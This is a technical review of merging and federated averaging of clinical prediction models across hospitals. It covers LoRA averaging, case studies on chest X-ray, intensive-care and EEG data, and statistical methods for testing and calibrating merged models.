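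Li, Reps and colleagues, in *Communication-Efficient Deep Learning Algorithms for Distributed Research Networks*, turn MAP into a procedure for hospitals with two rounds of communication:

1. Each hospital fine-tunes the same pretrained model on its own patients and sends the change in parameters to a server. It then downloads the other hospitals' changes.
2. A lead hospital sends everyone the same list of combinations. Each hospital builds those merged models, scores them on its own patients, fits its surface and sends back only the numbers that describe it.

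The lead hospital then works out the front, from which the group could choose the combination that is best for the worst-off hospital. No patient records leave any site. The published pseudocode adds the fine-tuned models themselves to the start model, but the formulas in the text add only the changes made by fine-tuning.

A new hospital with too few patients for fine-tuning could still join the second round, which only requires scoring models. Its surface would show which combination suits its patients. But every score would come from the same few patients, so testing more combinations would not reduce the noise from the small sample.

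The only medical test of MAP used more than 112,000 chest X-rays from one collection. The researchers divided the diagnoses into two tasks, one covering collapsed lung tissue and three other conditions, and the other covering nodules, masses and hernias. MAP tried 30 combinations and found nearly the same front, or set of best trade-offs between the tasks, as a direct search of 400. The shortcut therefore works for two tasks, but the test did not cover merging across hospitals because both tasks used the same data source.

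In the tests on ordinary images, the front contained better compromises than a single merge but did not match the separate models. For two tasks, average accuracy, weighted by randomly drawn preferences between the tasks, was 70.7% for MAP's solutions, 67.8% for plain averaging and 75.8% for the separate models. For eight tasks the figures were 73.0%, 64.4% and 90.6%. These networks had learned different tasks, which makes them harder to merge than networks that learned to predict one outcome at several hospitals. Li, Reps and colleagues plan to test next on electronic health records, with 17 benchmark prediction tasks.

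## Averaging once or over several rounds

The merges so far average finished models once. If the source hospitals are willing to keep training, they can restart from the merged model, average again and repeat. This is the multi-round averaging of federated learning, and the usual algorithm for it is called FedAvg. Baykara, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets*, write out one round for four hospitals. Hospital k trains from the shared parameters w, usually for one pass through its records, and ends with parameters wₖ. The server then computes the new shared parameters:

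w = Σ αₖwₖ

Here αₖ is either 1/K for K hospitals or hospital k's share of all the patients. The hospitals then train again from the new w, for T rounds in all. One-shot merging is the case T = 1.

### What a second round can repair

Suppose two hospitals each train a model with a single parameter θ. Hospital A's error is 2(θ − 0.30)² and hospital B's is 0.5(θ − 0.50)², so A's error is lowest at 0.30, B's is lowest at 0.50, and A's rises four times as much for the same distance from its minimum. Training on the pooled data would give 0.34, where the sum of the two errors is smallest. If each hospital trains to the end and they average their models once with equal shares, they get 0.40.

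In a second round, both hospitals start from 0.40 and take one small step down their own slope. With a step size of 0.1, A moves to 0.36 and B to 0.41, and the average is 0.385. Each further round removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.34, so after ten such rounds the parameter is at 0.343. Averaging after each small step gives more weight to a hospital with a steeper slope, while a plain average of finished models ignores differences in steepness.

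This works only if the hospitals stop early in each round. If they train to the end every time, they return 0.30 and 0.50 again and the average stays at 0.40. Researchers use the term client drift for this movement towards each hospital's own optimum. With a single parameter, shares of 0.8 and 0.2 would reach 0.34 in one merge, but a network's parameters depend on one another, so one share per hospital can't do the same for a network.

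Later rounds can also repair damage from the averaging itself. After one merge, the last layers receive features that no hospital trained them on. In the next round, each hospital trains all the merged layers together. But further rounds can't remove concept shift. If the true values are 0.30 at A and 0.50 at B, a shared value of 0.34 is wrong for both.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning*, derive a limit on how far one merge can end up from the multi-round result:

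difference ≤ L × τ × (total training steps) × m × ‖w₀‖

Here L measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move, τ is the largest change in the parameters relative to their starting size ‖w₀‖, and m is the number of sites. The formula ignores the size of the training steps, so it is useful mainly for showing which factors matter. One merge should be enough for a large pretrained model that fine-tuning barely changes, but probably not for a small network trained from scratch.

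Their experiments fit this. They fine-tuned a language model with 13 billion parameters at ten sites, keeping the total training the same whether they merged once or over three rounds. Merging once gave scores of 47.9% and 58.1% on two sets of questions, and three rounds gave 46.8% and 55.7%. With small networks, several rounds did better. But the language model had already scored 46.2% and 51.8% before any fine-tuning, so later rounds had little to add. The ten sites also held random parts of one dataset, which makes them more alike than ten hospitals would be. In a harder test, ten sites had data from one dataset and ten from another, and merging once still scored slightly higher.

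### Why adapters have to be multiplied out first

Repeated exchange is cheaper if the hospitals send only a small part of the network. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes a layer's pretrained parameters W₀ and learns a correction to them as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues (2026), in *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*, adapted BiomedCLIP, a network pretrained on 15 million figures from biomedical papers and their captions. In each of the image network's 12 blocks, they added an adapter to a layer of 2,304 × 768 parameters, about 1.8 million. The adapter has rank 8 and consists of two matrices, B (2,304 × 8) and A (8 × 768), with 24,576 parameters per layer. Each hospital sends about 1.13 MB per round, less than 1% of the full model.

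However, different factors can have the same product. Suppose B and A are single numbers, and one hospital learned B = 2 and A = 1 while another learned B = −2 and A = −1. Both corrections equal 2, but the B's and the A's each average to 0, so the merged correction is 0. Multiplying before averaging gives 2.

*FLAME* (2026) describes the general case. Any invertible mixing of the columns of B leaves the product unchanged if the rows of A undo it, so two sites can store the same correction as completely different pairs. This is a looser version of the permutation symmetry that spoils the average of separately trained networks. For two hospitals, the product of the averaged factors is

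¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

In the example this is ¼(2 + 2 − 2 − 2) = 0. The last two terms multiply one hospital's B by the other's A, which *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls "chimeric" products. The correct average differs from this one by ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂), or 2 in the example. This error disappears if the hospitals share either factor, so hospitals that freeze the same A and train only B can average their B's directly. Otherwise, according to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error compounds over successive rounds.

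Poudel and colleagues avoided the problem with a method called FlexLoRA. The server multiplies out each hospital's factors, averages the full-size corrections and uses a singular value decomposition to split the average into two new factors. The average of four corrections of rank 8 can have a rank of up to 32, so reducing it to rank 8 loses part of it, but here the reduced version kept about 95% of the average, measured by its singular values.

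With this method, merging the four adapters once gave a mean AUROC of 0.781. Averaging the factors separately gave 0.684, about the same as BiomedCLIP with no adapter (0.687). The wrong order lowered AUROC by 0.097 and erased the gain from the hospitals' training. The researchers tested this only for a single merge.

### Four chest X-ray cohorts

The four cohorts were NIH ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert from the United States, VinDr-CXR from Vietnam and PadChest from Spain. The scores are average AUROCs for five findings labeled in all four, such as an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. Each cohort's adapter first trained for up to five passes through that cohort's images. In the multi-round version, the adapters trained for one pass per round for five rounds, so the total training was about the same.

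| Test cohort | Best single-cohort model | One merge | Five rounds | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.771 | 0.744 | 0.771 | 0.790 |
| CheXpert | 0.694 | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.685 |
| VinDr | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.847 | 0.885 |
| PadChest | 0.887 | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.888 |
| Mean over the four | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.812 |

The last row compares models that each have to serve all four cohorts. The best single model there is the NIH model, which one merge beats by 0.005 and five rounds beat by 0.026. But a hospital cares about its own patients, and the other rows compare the merged models with the best single model for each test cohort. One merge beats that model only on CheXpert. Five rounds beat it on CheXpert and VinDr, tie on NIH and do worse on PadChest, where the local model was already strong.

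Weighting the adapters by number of training images instead of equally lowered the mean for a single merge from 0.781 to 0.743. CheXpert has half of all the training images, but its adapter was the weakest, with a mean of 0.618, which is worse than using no adapter. The researchers suspect the cause is its labels, in which they counted every uncertain finding as present.

The study has a serious gap for a new hospital, because every test cohort was also a training cohort. One merge beat the best adapter borrowed from another cohort on all four test sets, by 0.007 to 0.022, but a quarter of that merge came from the test cohort's own adapter. Merging three adapters and testing on the fourth cohort would have been a fair test and needed no further training.

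The smaller differences are also uncertain. All the results come from one random seed, and the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test images, not variation between training runs. Even without that variation, the interval for five rounds on VinDr, 0.81 to 0.88, includes the local model's 0.831. Pooled training made three passes through the data instead of five, so its column is a rough guide, not an upper limit.

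### Three intensive-care systems

*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* covers 122,251 intensive-care stays at the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The researchers converted all the records to one format, then trained a network of 76.9 million parameters, from random starting values, to predict the next event in a patient's record. They fitted logistic regressions to the network's features to predict 12 outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. These regressions used the target site's own training patients, so every score below includes some local adaptation.

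Each model trained for one pass through the records. In the ten-round version, each hospital trained on a tenth of its records per round, so the extra rounds added communication but no training.

| Target | Better of the two other sites' models | One merge | Ten rounds | Local model | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.770 | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| Northwestern | 0.783 | 0.779 | 0.790 | 0.794 | 0.802 |
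| Boston | 0.772 | 0.764 | 0.784 | 0.798 | 0.808 |
| Mean | 0.775 | 0.767 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.800 |

A single merge did worse than the better borrowed model at all three sites, even though the merged model drew on the target's own records and the borrowed model did not. Its score matched the average over all six possible transfers (0.768), so a hospital would have done as well, on average, by picking one of the other two models at random. Each score has a margin of about 0.01, but the merged model was behind each time. Wang and colleagues expect a single merge to fall short for networks like this one, which started from random values and changed a lot in training.

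More rounds recovered part of the loss. The mean rose to 0.779 after five rounds and 0.781 after ten, and was still 0.781 after 50. Ten rounds did not beat local training at any site. How the server combined the models also mattered. FedAdam, an adaptive rule that adjusts the size of the server's steps during training, was 0.13 to 0.17 below pooled training.

There was little to gain from the other hospitals. After five passes through the records, the local models scored 0.810 and the pooled model 0.816. A local model built from decision trees scored 0.793, better than the neural network after ten rounds of exchange. These hospital systems are large, and the smallest had about 15,000 stays for training.

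Two of the systems trained a model together, and it did better than local training at the third when local records were few. This case is closest to a new hospital's situation. Local training caught up after about 3,000 stays, though the number varied with the site and the measure. Chicago collected its 22,000 stays over seven years, so 3,000 is about one year's patients there. A small unit with 300 suitable stays a year would need ten years, and the model from elsewhere would do better for most of that time.

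### When the largest hospital dominates every round

Averaging over several rounds does not help if the same hospital dominates the average in every round. Baykara and colleagues trained a small network to predict from two-second stretches of EEG whether a seizure would follow within an hour. CHB-MIT, a set of recordings mostly from children, supplied 77% of the stretches. The rest came from newborns in Helsinki, adults in Siena and children at a sleep clinic (NCH).

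| Method | CHB-MIT | Helsinki | Siena | NCH | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by size | 0.952 | 0.518 | 0.635 | 0.495 | 0.650 |
| Equal shares | 0.910 | 0.592 | 0.754 | 0.573 | 0.707 |
| Equal shares, 10,000 stretches each per round | 0.907 | 0.902 | 0.858 | 0.759 | 0.856 |
| Pooled training | 0.916 | 0.966 | 0.851 | 0.734 | 0.874 |

When each hospital's share of the average was set by its size, the merged model was no better than guessing in Helsinki and at NCH. Equal shares helped only a little, probably because CHB-MIT still took about 14 times as many training steps per round as Helsinki, so its parameters moved much further from the common starting point and pulled the average with them. When every hospital trained on 10,000 random stretches per round, the mean rose to 0.856, close to pooled training.

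The amount of training between exchanges needs to be chosen carefully. The mean was 0.726 with 1,000 stretches per round and 0.805 with 40,000. The researchers compared these settings on the test sets, so the 0.856 is slightly optimistic.

Helsinki still had little reason to use the shared model for its own patients. Its local model classified 96.4% of its test stretches correctly, compared with 81.7% for the balanced shared model. The local figure may be too high, because neighbouring stretches overlap and a model can score well by recognising patients if their recordings are in both the training and test sets. At NCH, the shared model classified 68.7% correctly and the local one 63.9%. The Helsinki model got only 46.3% right there, so a model from one hospital could be useless at another with different patients.

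### The FL-Net test on unseen clinics

*Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared model on clinics that took no part in its training. FL-Net is a software platform that lets hospitals find suitable patients, approve a study and train a model together. The data covered 101,766 hospital stays of patients with diabetes, and the model predicted readmission within 30 days. Between 3 and 50 clinics trained a small network for ten rounds, and the researchers tested it on 26 other clinics.

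The results in the main text and the supplement contradict each other. For 50 training clinics, the main text gives an AUROC on the unseen clinics of 0.597 for the federated model and 0.613 for the pooled one, while the supplement gives 0.554 and 0.654. Federated averaging is therefore nearly as good as pooling in the main text but much worse in the supplement. In the supplement, the pooled model is ahead by about 0.1 for every number of training clinics, but in the main text the federated model has the higher AUROC in four of the seven settings.

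The researchers also simulated the clinics, by cutting the dataset into 130 equal slices without following the boundaries of the hospitals it came from. The unseen clinics therefore probably differed from the training clinics much less than a new hospital would. The researchers did not test a model averaged only once, or any one clinic's model, on the unseen clinics. The experiment can show that the software works, but not whether several rounds of averaging are better than one, or whether either beats the best single clinic's model.

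On the participating clinics' own held-out patients, the shared model ranked them by risk better than the local models did. The AUROC rose from 0.588 to 0.629 with three clinics and from 0.542 to 0.635 with 50. But its predicted probabilities were worse. With three clinics, the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome (lower is better), rose from 0.159 to 0.264. About 11% of patients in the unseen clinics returned within 30 days, and at that rate a model that gave everyone a risk of 11% would score 0.10. A hospital that received this shared model would have to recalibrate it before showing anyone its predicted risks.

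### What repeated exchange costs

Wang and colleagues calculate that if each of m sites sends and receives a model of size S in each of T rounds, the total traffic is 2mTS. For the chest X-ray adapters, five rounds among four sites come to about 45 MB. The intensive-care network is about 300 MB, so ten rounds among three sites come to 18 GB, which is still easy for a hospital to handle. Wang and colleagues' largest language model is 50 GB, so a single round among ten sites comes to 1,000 GB.

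The harder part is getting people's time and permission. On FL-Net, each hospital reviews the request, can exclude individual patients and has to agree before training starts. The software then fixes the list of participants, and a hospital that agrees later can't join that run. In *Towards One-shot Federated Learning*, a survey of single-round methods, Amato, Qiu and colleagues (2025) add that every exchange of parameters is another chance to leak information about patients. They also warn that a single round often performs badly when the sites' data differ a lot, which is when hospitals would want to combine models.

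Hospitals can use fewer rounds if they train longer in each. In *Complexity and Scale in AI-Assisted Workflow Management* (2026), ten rounds with more local training matched 50 rounds on two sets of medical images. Accuracy was 94.2% against 93.6% on one and 67.6% against 66.1% on the other, and the time fell from 24.3 hours to 4.6. In the seizure study, however, longer local training never helped consistently and sometimes hurt the smaller sites. The difference may lie in how unlike the sites were, because drift during local training is harmless when all the hospitals' models are moving toward nearly the same weights.

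For the last layer of a network, one round can be exactly as good as many. Mahanipour and Khamfroush (2026), in *One Round Is All You Need*, have every hospital run its X-rays through the same frozen network. If H is the table of features, with one row per image, and y lists the labels for a disease, the hospital sends HᵀH and Hᵀy. The server adds these up over the hospitals and solves one equation:

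w = (Σ HᵀH + γI)⁻¹ Σ Hᵀy

Here γ is a small penalty that keeps the solution stable, and I is the identity matrix. The result is identical to the last layer that the same regression would learn from all the images together, however much the hospitals differ. As in linear regression, summary matrices are enough to recover the pooled model. On a chest X-ray collection divided among simulated hospitals that each labelled only some diseases, the method's AUROC was up to 13 points higher than that of one that needs 500 rounds. The method's scores are not probabilities, because it rescales the labels to balance rare and common diseases. It also can't improve the frozen features, so it suits hospitals that already share a good pretrained network.

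Several rounds of averaging are therefore worth arranging when the hospitals are already working together, none has enough patients alone, and the network has to change a lot in training. Five to ten rounds are probably enough, judging by the intensive-care study. A hospital with many thousands of suitable records can expect to gain little from the extra rounds.

### When only finished models are available

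A hospital that downloads published models can't ask their makers for another round of training. The training data may no longer exist, or the teams may have moved on. The hospital can still get part of the effect of a second round by merging the models and fine-tuning the result on its own patients' data, which lets the layers adjust to one another again. However, this fine-tuning uses only local data, so it can't recover what the merge lost from the source models, and a hospital with few cases can't fine-tune for long without overfitting.

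Finished models can arrive at different times. Wang and colleagues merged updates from ten sites into a language model one after another. The model's score rose as they added more, and ended level with the score from merging all ten at once. A hospital could likewise merge two source models first and add a third when it becomes available, as long as all three were trained from the same pretrained network.

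If a source publishes an adapter, the hospital should multiply the adapter's factors together before averaging. The hospital has nothing to send back, so it doesn't need to split the result again. It can add the averaged correction to the pretrained parameters at full rank, which avoids the small loss that Poudel and colleagues accepted at each exchange. Models published with the corrections already added can go straight into the average.

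## Testing whether the merged model beats its sources

Studies of merging often omit one or more of the simpler options a merged model has to beat, which can make the merge look better than it is. A fair test includes six comparisons.

| Compare the merged model with | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Every source model alone | Whether one source did better than the merge |
| The source the hospital would have picked in advance | Whether a simple rule for picking one source would have done as well |
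| A model trained on local patients | Whether the hospital needed to borrow at all |
| The ensemble of the sources | Whether averaging the parameters lost something the sources had learned |
| Pooled training | How much more the same records could give |
| The shared starting model | Whether the gain came from pretraining instead of the hospitals' data |

### Giving every baseline the same chance

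Each source model should get the same treatment as the merged model. If a hospital fine-tunes the merged model on 200 local patients, it should fine-tune every source model on those 200 patients too, or gains from fine-tuning will be mistaken for gains from merging. Some studies leave the individual source models out of the comparison, as Ambekar and colleagues do in their main results on entropy-adaptive merging.

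The source model that scores best on the test set is a hard baseline to beat, because nobody knows beforehand which one it will be. The average score of the source models is easy to beat. A realistic baseline is the model the new hospital would have picked by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the one from the largest hospital or the one that scores best on a few local patients set aside for this choice.

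A ratio of two accuracies doesn't show how good the baseline was. *Model Merging for Medical LVLMs* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both medical images and text, divides the merged model's accuracy on each of eight kinds of image by the accuracy of a model fine-tuned for that kind. A ratio of 0.9 could stand for 54% against 60% or for 81% against 90%. The ratio also measures how much accuracy merging loses on tasks the separate models learned, whereas a new hospital wants to know how much merging helps with patients who weren't in any source model's training data.

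Which model performs better can depend on the measure. When Tranchellini and colleagues trained a local sepsis model on 10% of the Bern records, its AUROC was slightly below that of a model trained on the eICU database. But the local model had the higher normalised area under the precision-recall curve, at 2.24 compared with 1.94. Researchers should therefore name their main measure before they see the results.

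*Altair-Nidhogg* explains that an ensemble helps separate two questions: whether the source models contain the needed information, and whether one set of parameters can hold it. If the ensemble does well and the merged model does badly, the averaging caused the problem, and matching the units or adding a round of training may help. If both do badly, the sources probably don't suit the hospital. *M-Loss* (2026) proposes a way to measure the gap between a merged model and the ensemble using limited unlabelled data. A hospital could use it before it has any outcomes, but a small gap would not show that either one predicts correctly.

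Comparing pooled training with local training gives a rough estimate of how much a merged model could gain. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, pooling records from three health systems raised a decision-tree model's average AUROC by only 0.002 over local training, so a merge probably had little to add there. Pooling is not a strict upper limit, since methods that give less weight to unsuitable hospitals can beat it. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* reports that its method matched or outperformed pooled learning at nine of ten sites in predicting dementia progression, though that count combines wins and ties.

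### Testing at a hospital that supplied no training data

A merged model should be tested on patients from a hospital whose data trained none of its source models. Researchers with data from K hospitals can train on K − 1 of them, test on the one left out, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* uses this design, called internal–external validation, to evaluate predictions of deaths in hospital. The spread of the results matters as much as their average, because performance at any one new hospital may be better or worse than the average. The chest X-ray comparison by Poudel and colleagues does not include such a test.

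All the models must be tested on the same patients. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of predicting antibiotic resistance at four sites, scored models on a site's test subset if the site had supplied training data and on its full cohort if it had not. At one site, MGB, the pooled models were therefore scored on a median of 3,729 bacterial cultures and the Stanford model on 18,869. The researchers state that this comparison doesn't match patients. They also left out one site at a time and scored the competing models on identical cultures.

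All of a patient's records must go on the same side of the split between training and test, or the model can score well by recognising the patient. Poudel and colleagues had to split their Vietnamese cohort by image because the public data had no patient identifiers. Merging adds two ways for test patients or images to end up in the training data. The target hospital's patients may have been treated at a source hospital, and the pretrained model that all the sources started from may have been trained on the public images later used for testing.

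The hospital also has to choose the sources, the shares, the length of fine-tuning and the alarm threshold without using the test patients. Suppose ten sets of shares all have a true AUROC of 0.76, and each score has a typical chance error of 0.03. If these errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for similar models tested on the same patients, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.02 too high on average. Many of the gains reported for merging are no larger than that. *ARMD-Predict* chose among its pooled models by their AUROC at MGB, and it acknowledges that its evaluation there is not independent of that choice.

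A hospital with few cases can reuse them through cross-validation, in which each group of patients serves as the test group once. In each round, the hospital must redo every choice, including each source model's share in the merge, using only the patients outside the test group.

### How few events undo a comparison

The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, which is usually the patients who had the outcome (the events). The Hanley–McNeil formula gives its standard error:

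SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of patients with the outcome and n₀ the number without. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random patients with the outcome both rank above one without it. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one patient with the outcome ranks above two without it. For an AUROC of 0.76 and 1,000 patients without the outcome, the results are:

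| Patients with the outcome | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | ±0.32 |
| 10 | 0.09 | ±0.17 |
| 30 | 0.05 | ±0.10 |
| 100 | 0.03 | ±0.06 |
| 200 | 0.02 | ±0.04 |

With three events, the interval runs from 0.44 to 1.08. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the formula is crude with so few events, but the interval is still too wide to distinguish a good model from a useless one. Increasing the number of patients without the outcome from 1,000 to 10,000 would leave the standard error at 0.16. The smallest Connecticut hospital had about three events in each test set, and the AUROC of Yin and colleagues' clustered model had a standard deviation of 0.17 there over ten random splits, close to what the formula predicts.

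*A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* compared seven algorithms on 181 young people with depression, nine of whom attempted suicide. The best two had AUROCs of 0.831 and 0.811. By the formula, the standard error of the higher AUROC is about 0.085, roughly four times the difference between the two. The paper also describes its confidence intervals as wide.

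The number of events needed depends on what the test has to show. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites similar advice of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, and preferably more than 250 of each, but finds that simulations tailored to the model are more reliable than such rules. Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, also recommends calculating the number for each model and setting.

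Small hospitals rarely have 100 events to set aside for testing. A test set with 30 events can still reveal a model that fails badly, such as one that falls from 0.85 to 0.55. To choose between two merging methods that differ by 0.02, these hospitals would do better to rely on published tests across many left-out hospitals.

### Paired tests and repeated training

Two models tested on the same patients tend to make the same mistakes, so their difference is more certain than either score alone. If r is the correlation between the two chance errors,

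SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If the merged model and a source model are tested on the same patients, and their AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.8, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.019. Treating the AUROCs as independent would give 0.042. A gain of 0.04 is about twice the paired standard error but smaller than the independent one, so only a paired test would detect it. DeLong's test estimates the correlation from the patients' scores. The bootstrap accounts for it by resampling the test patients with replacement thousands of times and recording the difference in AUROC each time. Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap ignores the pairing and can miss a real gain.

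Neither method accounts for randomness in training. A network's result depends on its random starting values and the order of its training patients, both set by a number called the seed. *Altair-Nidhogg* reports two training runs of its pooled model because its confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test items. A hospital that downloads finished models and merges them once doesn't need to repeat the training, since those are the models it will use. But a paper that claims a merging method works in general should retrain the source models with several seeds.

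Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, show how far the conclusion can depend on what counts as a repeat. They trained networks to detect mouth cancer in images of stained tissue, and made five simulated centres by recolouring images from a single collection. For each method, they trained on four centres, tested on the fifth and used three seeds, which gave 15 runs. Their method had an average AUROC of 90.6% at the left-out centres, against 89.4% for standard training. They analysed this gain in three ways:

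- Over the test images, the gain was 1.15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 2.27.
- Over the 15 runs, their method won ten. Randomly reversing the sign of each run's difference gave an average difference at least as large 5.6% of the time (P = 0.056).
- Over the five centres, the estimated gain was 0.49 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +2.5.

The third estimate is the relevant one for a new hospital, because the hospital will be a new centre rather than another image from a known one. This estimate is smaller partly because Hua and Zhou averaged the predictions from the three seeds at each centre, which helped the weaker methods more.

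They also applied Holm's correction, because they had compared their method with nine others and one of nine comparisons can easily look good by chance. The correction multiplies the smallest P value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. It raised one P value from 0.008 to 0.058 and left only two of the nine gains with P values below 0.05.

### Measuring calibration

A test of the merged model should also check whether its predicted risks match what happens. Researchers can do this by fitting a small regression to the test patients' outcomes:

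log-odds of the outcome = a₀ + b × (the model's log-odds)

The calibration slope b is 1 for a perfectly scaled model. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If a₀ is 0 and b is 0.44, a predicted 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 72%, and a predicted 10% to about 28%. Fixing b at 1 and fitting only the constant gives calibration-in-the-large. It is 0 when the average predicted risk is right, positive when the model predicts too little risk and negative when it predicts too much.

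A model can have a good calibration slope and still misstate the average risk. At the simulated centres in the oral-cancer study, Hua and Zhou's method had an average slope of 0.99, compared with 0.44 for standard training. But its calibration-in-the-large was +1.04, so an image with a predicted cancer risk of 50% had a true risk of about 74%. Every method they tested understated the risk on average, and they conclude that a new site would have to recalibrate any of them on a small labelled sample.

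The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates across groups of patients with similar predicted risk. The result depends on how the patients are grouped. With 15 groups of equal size, the new method had an error of 0.120 and the best older one 0.090. With groups that each covered an equal range of predicted risk, the new method had the lowest error. A plotted calibration curve is more informative than these numbers, but many studies leave it out. *Risk prediction models for central venous catheter-related complications in children*, a systematic review, found curves in only seven of 15 studies. Some of the others relied on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which checks for a significant mismatch between predicted and observed cases. With few patients, the test can miss a mismatch because it has little power.

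Estimating the calibration slope precisely takes more events than estimating the AUROC. *Development and Validation of Multivariable Prediction Models for In-Hospital Death*, a study of hip-fracture surgery, set precision targets for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, the AUROC and the calibration slope, and calculated that it needed 13,751 patients, 798 of whom would die. The target for the ratio needs only about 16 deaths, and the AUROC target needs about 180 by the Hanley–McNeil formula, so the 798 comes from the slope target. A hospital with 30 events can usefully correct the average risk but has too few to adjust the slope reliably.

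### Correcting for a different outcome rate

Under pure prevalence shift, the hospital corrects the predictions by adding the same amount to every patient's log-odds. If 5% of the source patients and 10% of the target patients have the outcome, the overall odds rise from 1/19 to 1/9, a factor of 2.11, so the amount to add is ln 2.11 = 0.75. A predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.53, or a risk of 34.5%.

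In a logistic regression, the merged intercept is the weighted average of the sources' intercepts, so its correction for the new hospital's outcome rate is the same weighted average of the sources' corrections. Suppose one source has a 5% outcome rate and a weight of 0.7, another has a 20% rate and a weight of 0.3, and the new hospital's rate is 10%. The sources need corrections of +0.75 and −0.81, so the merged model needs +0.28. Using the sources' average rate of 9.5% instead would give only +0.06. In a neural network, averaging the parameters does not average the log-odds, so the new hospital should estimate the correction directly from its own outcomes.

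The correction is wrong if the death rate differs because the patients do and the model already accounts for that difference. Suppose deaths are twice as common at the target hospital because its patients are older, and the model includes age with the right coefficient. Its predictions will already average the correct 10%, and adding 0.75 to the log-odds would turn a correct prediction of 20% into 34.5%. A hospital should therefore compare the model's average prediction with its own death rate before applying the correction.

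The correction also fails under concept shift. If only patients with liver disease have a higher risk than at the source hospital, a uniform increase overstates the risk for everyone else and probably still understates it for patients with liver disease. More frequent testing causes a similar problem because it can raise the recorded rate by finding milder cases, which differ from those the source model was trained on. In both situations, the correction can make the average risk right but leave individual risks wrong, so the hospital should check the calibration curve afterwards on patients it did not use to set the correction.

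### What happened on a real outside cohort

After comparing the methods on simulated centres, Hua and Zhou trained standard networks and their own method on all five centres. They then tested both once, without changing them, on ORCHID, a cohort of 1,264 images from 150 patients at other institutions. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Test images | Standard training | Hua and Zhou's method |
|---|---|---|
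| Held-out images from the simulated centres used in training | 95.2 | 94.5 |
| A simulated centre left out of training | 89.4 | 90.6 |
| The outside cohort | 58.0 | 50.2 |

On the outside cohort, both methods performed close to chance. Their scores varied by about eight points between seeds, so the difference between the two methods means little. Both labelled most images as cancer and recognised only 30% to 35% of the normal ones.

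The area under the precision-recall curve was still high on the ORCHID images, at 90.1% for standard training and 87.3% for the new method. Guessing would score about 87% because 87% of the images showed cancer, so this measure can't be interpreted without knowing the share of images that show cancer.

Hua and Zhou think the main cause was magnification. The ORCHID images had a higher magnification than the training images, so the tissue appeared about twice as large as in the closest training images. The simulated centres differed only in colour. In an earlier test, training at one magnification and testing at another had already reduced all ten methods to AUROCs between 55% and 66%. The normal tissue in the outside cohort also came from a different population and was prepared differently, so the shift had more than one cause.

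The study did not merge any models, but source models trained on those recoloured images would share the same weakness, and averaging their parameters would probably not remove it. A simulated shift tests only the differences the researchers thought to simulate. The same limit applies to studies that make "hospitals" by slicing one dataset, as the FL-Net readmission study did.

The training data also had faults. Sixteen groups of files were byte-identical, and in 14 of them the same image was labelled both normal and cancer. Removing these images and other duplicates, and keeping near-duplicates on one side of each split, raised the AUROC at left-out simulated centres by about 1.5 points for both methods. The collection contains about five images per patient but no patient identifiers, so images from the same patient could still appear in both training and test sets.

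### A checklist for a published claim

A merged model can perform better than its sources on average but worse for one group of patients. If a test has 100 events and a group has a quarter of them, the standard error of that group's AUROC is about 0.06, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the merged model is no worse for that group.

- Does the paper show every source model alone, with the same local fine-tuning as the merge?
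- Does it include a local model, an ensemble, pooled training and the shared starting model, or explain why it can't?
- Did any test patients come from a real hospital that supplied no training data?
- Did the researchers split the data by patient, and choose the shares and settings without the test patients?
- How many patients in the test had the outcome? Below 100, treat small gains as unproven.
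- Did the researchers compare the models on the same patients, with a paired test and, for neural networks, several seeds?
- Does the paper show a calibration curve, and does it give the outcome rate at each hospital?
- Does it report AUROC and calibration by age, sex, ethnicity and main diagnosis, with the number of events in each group?
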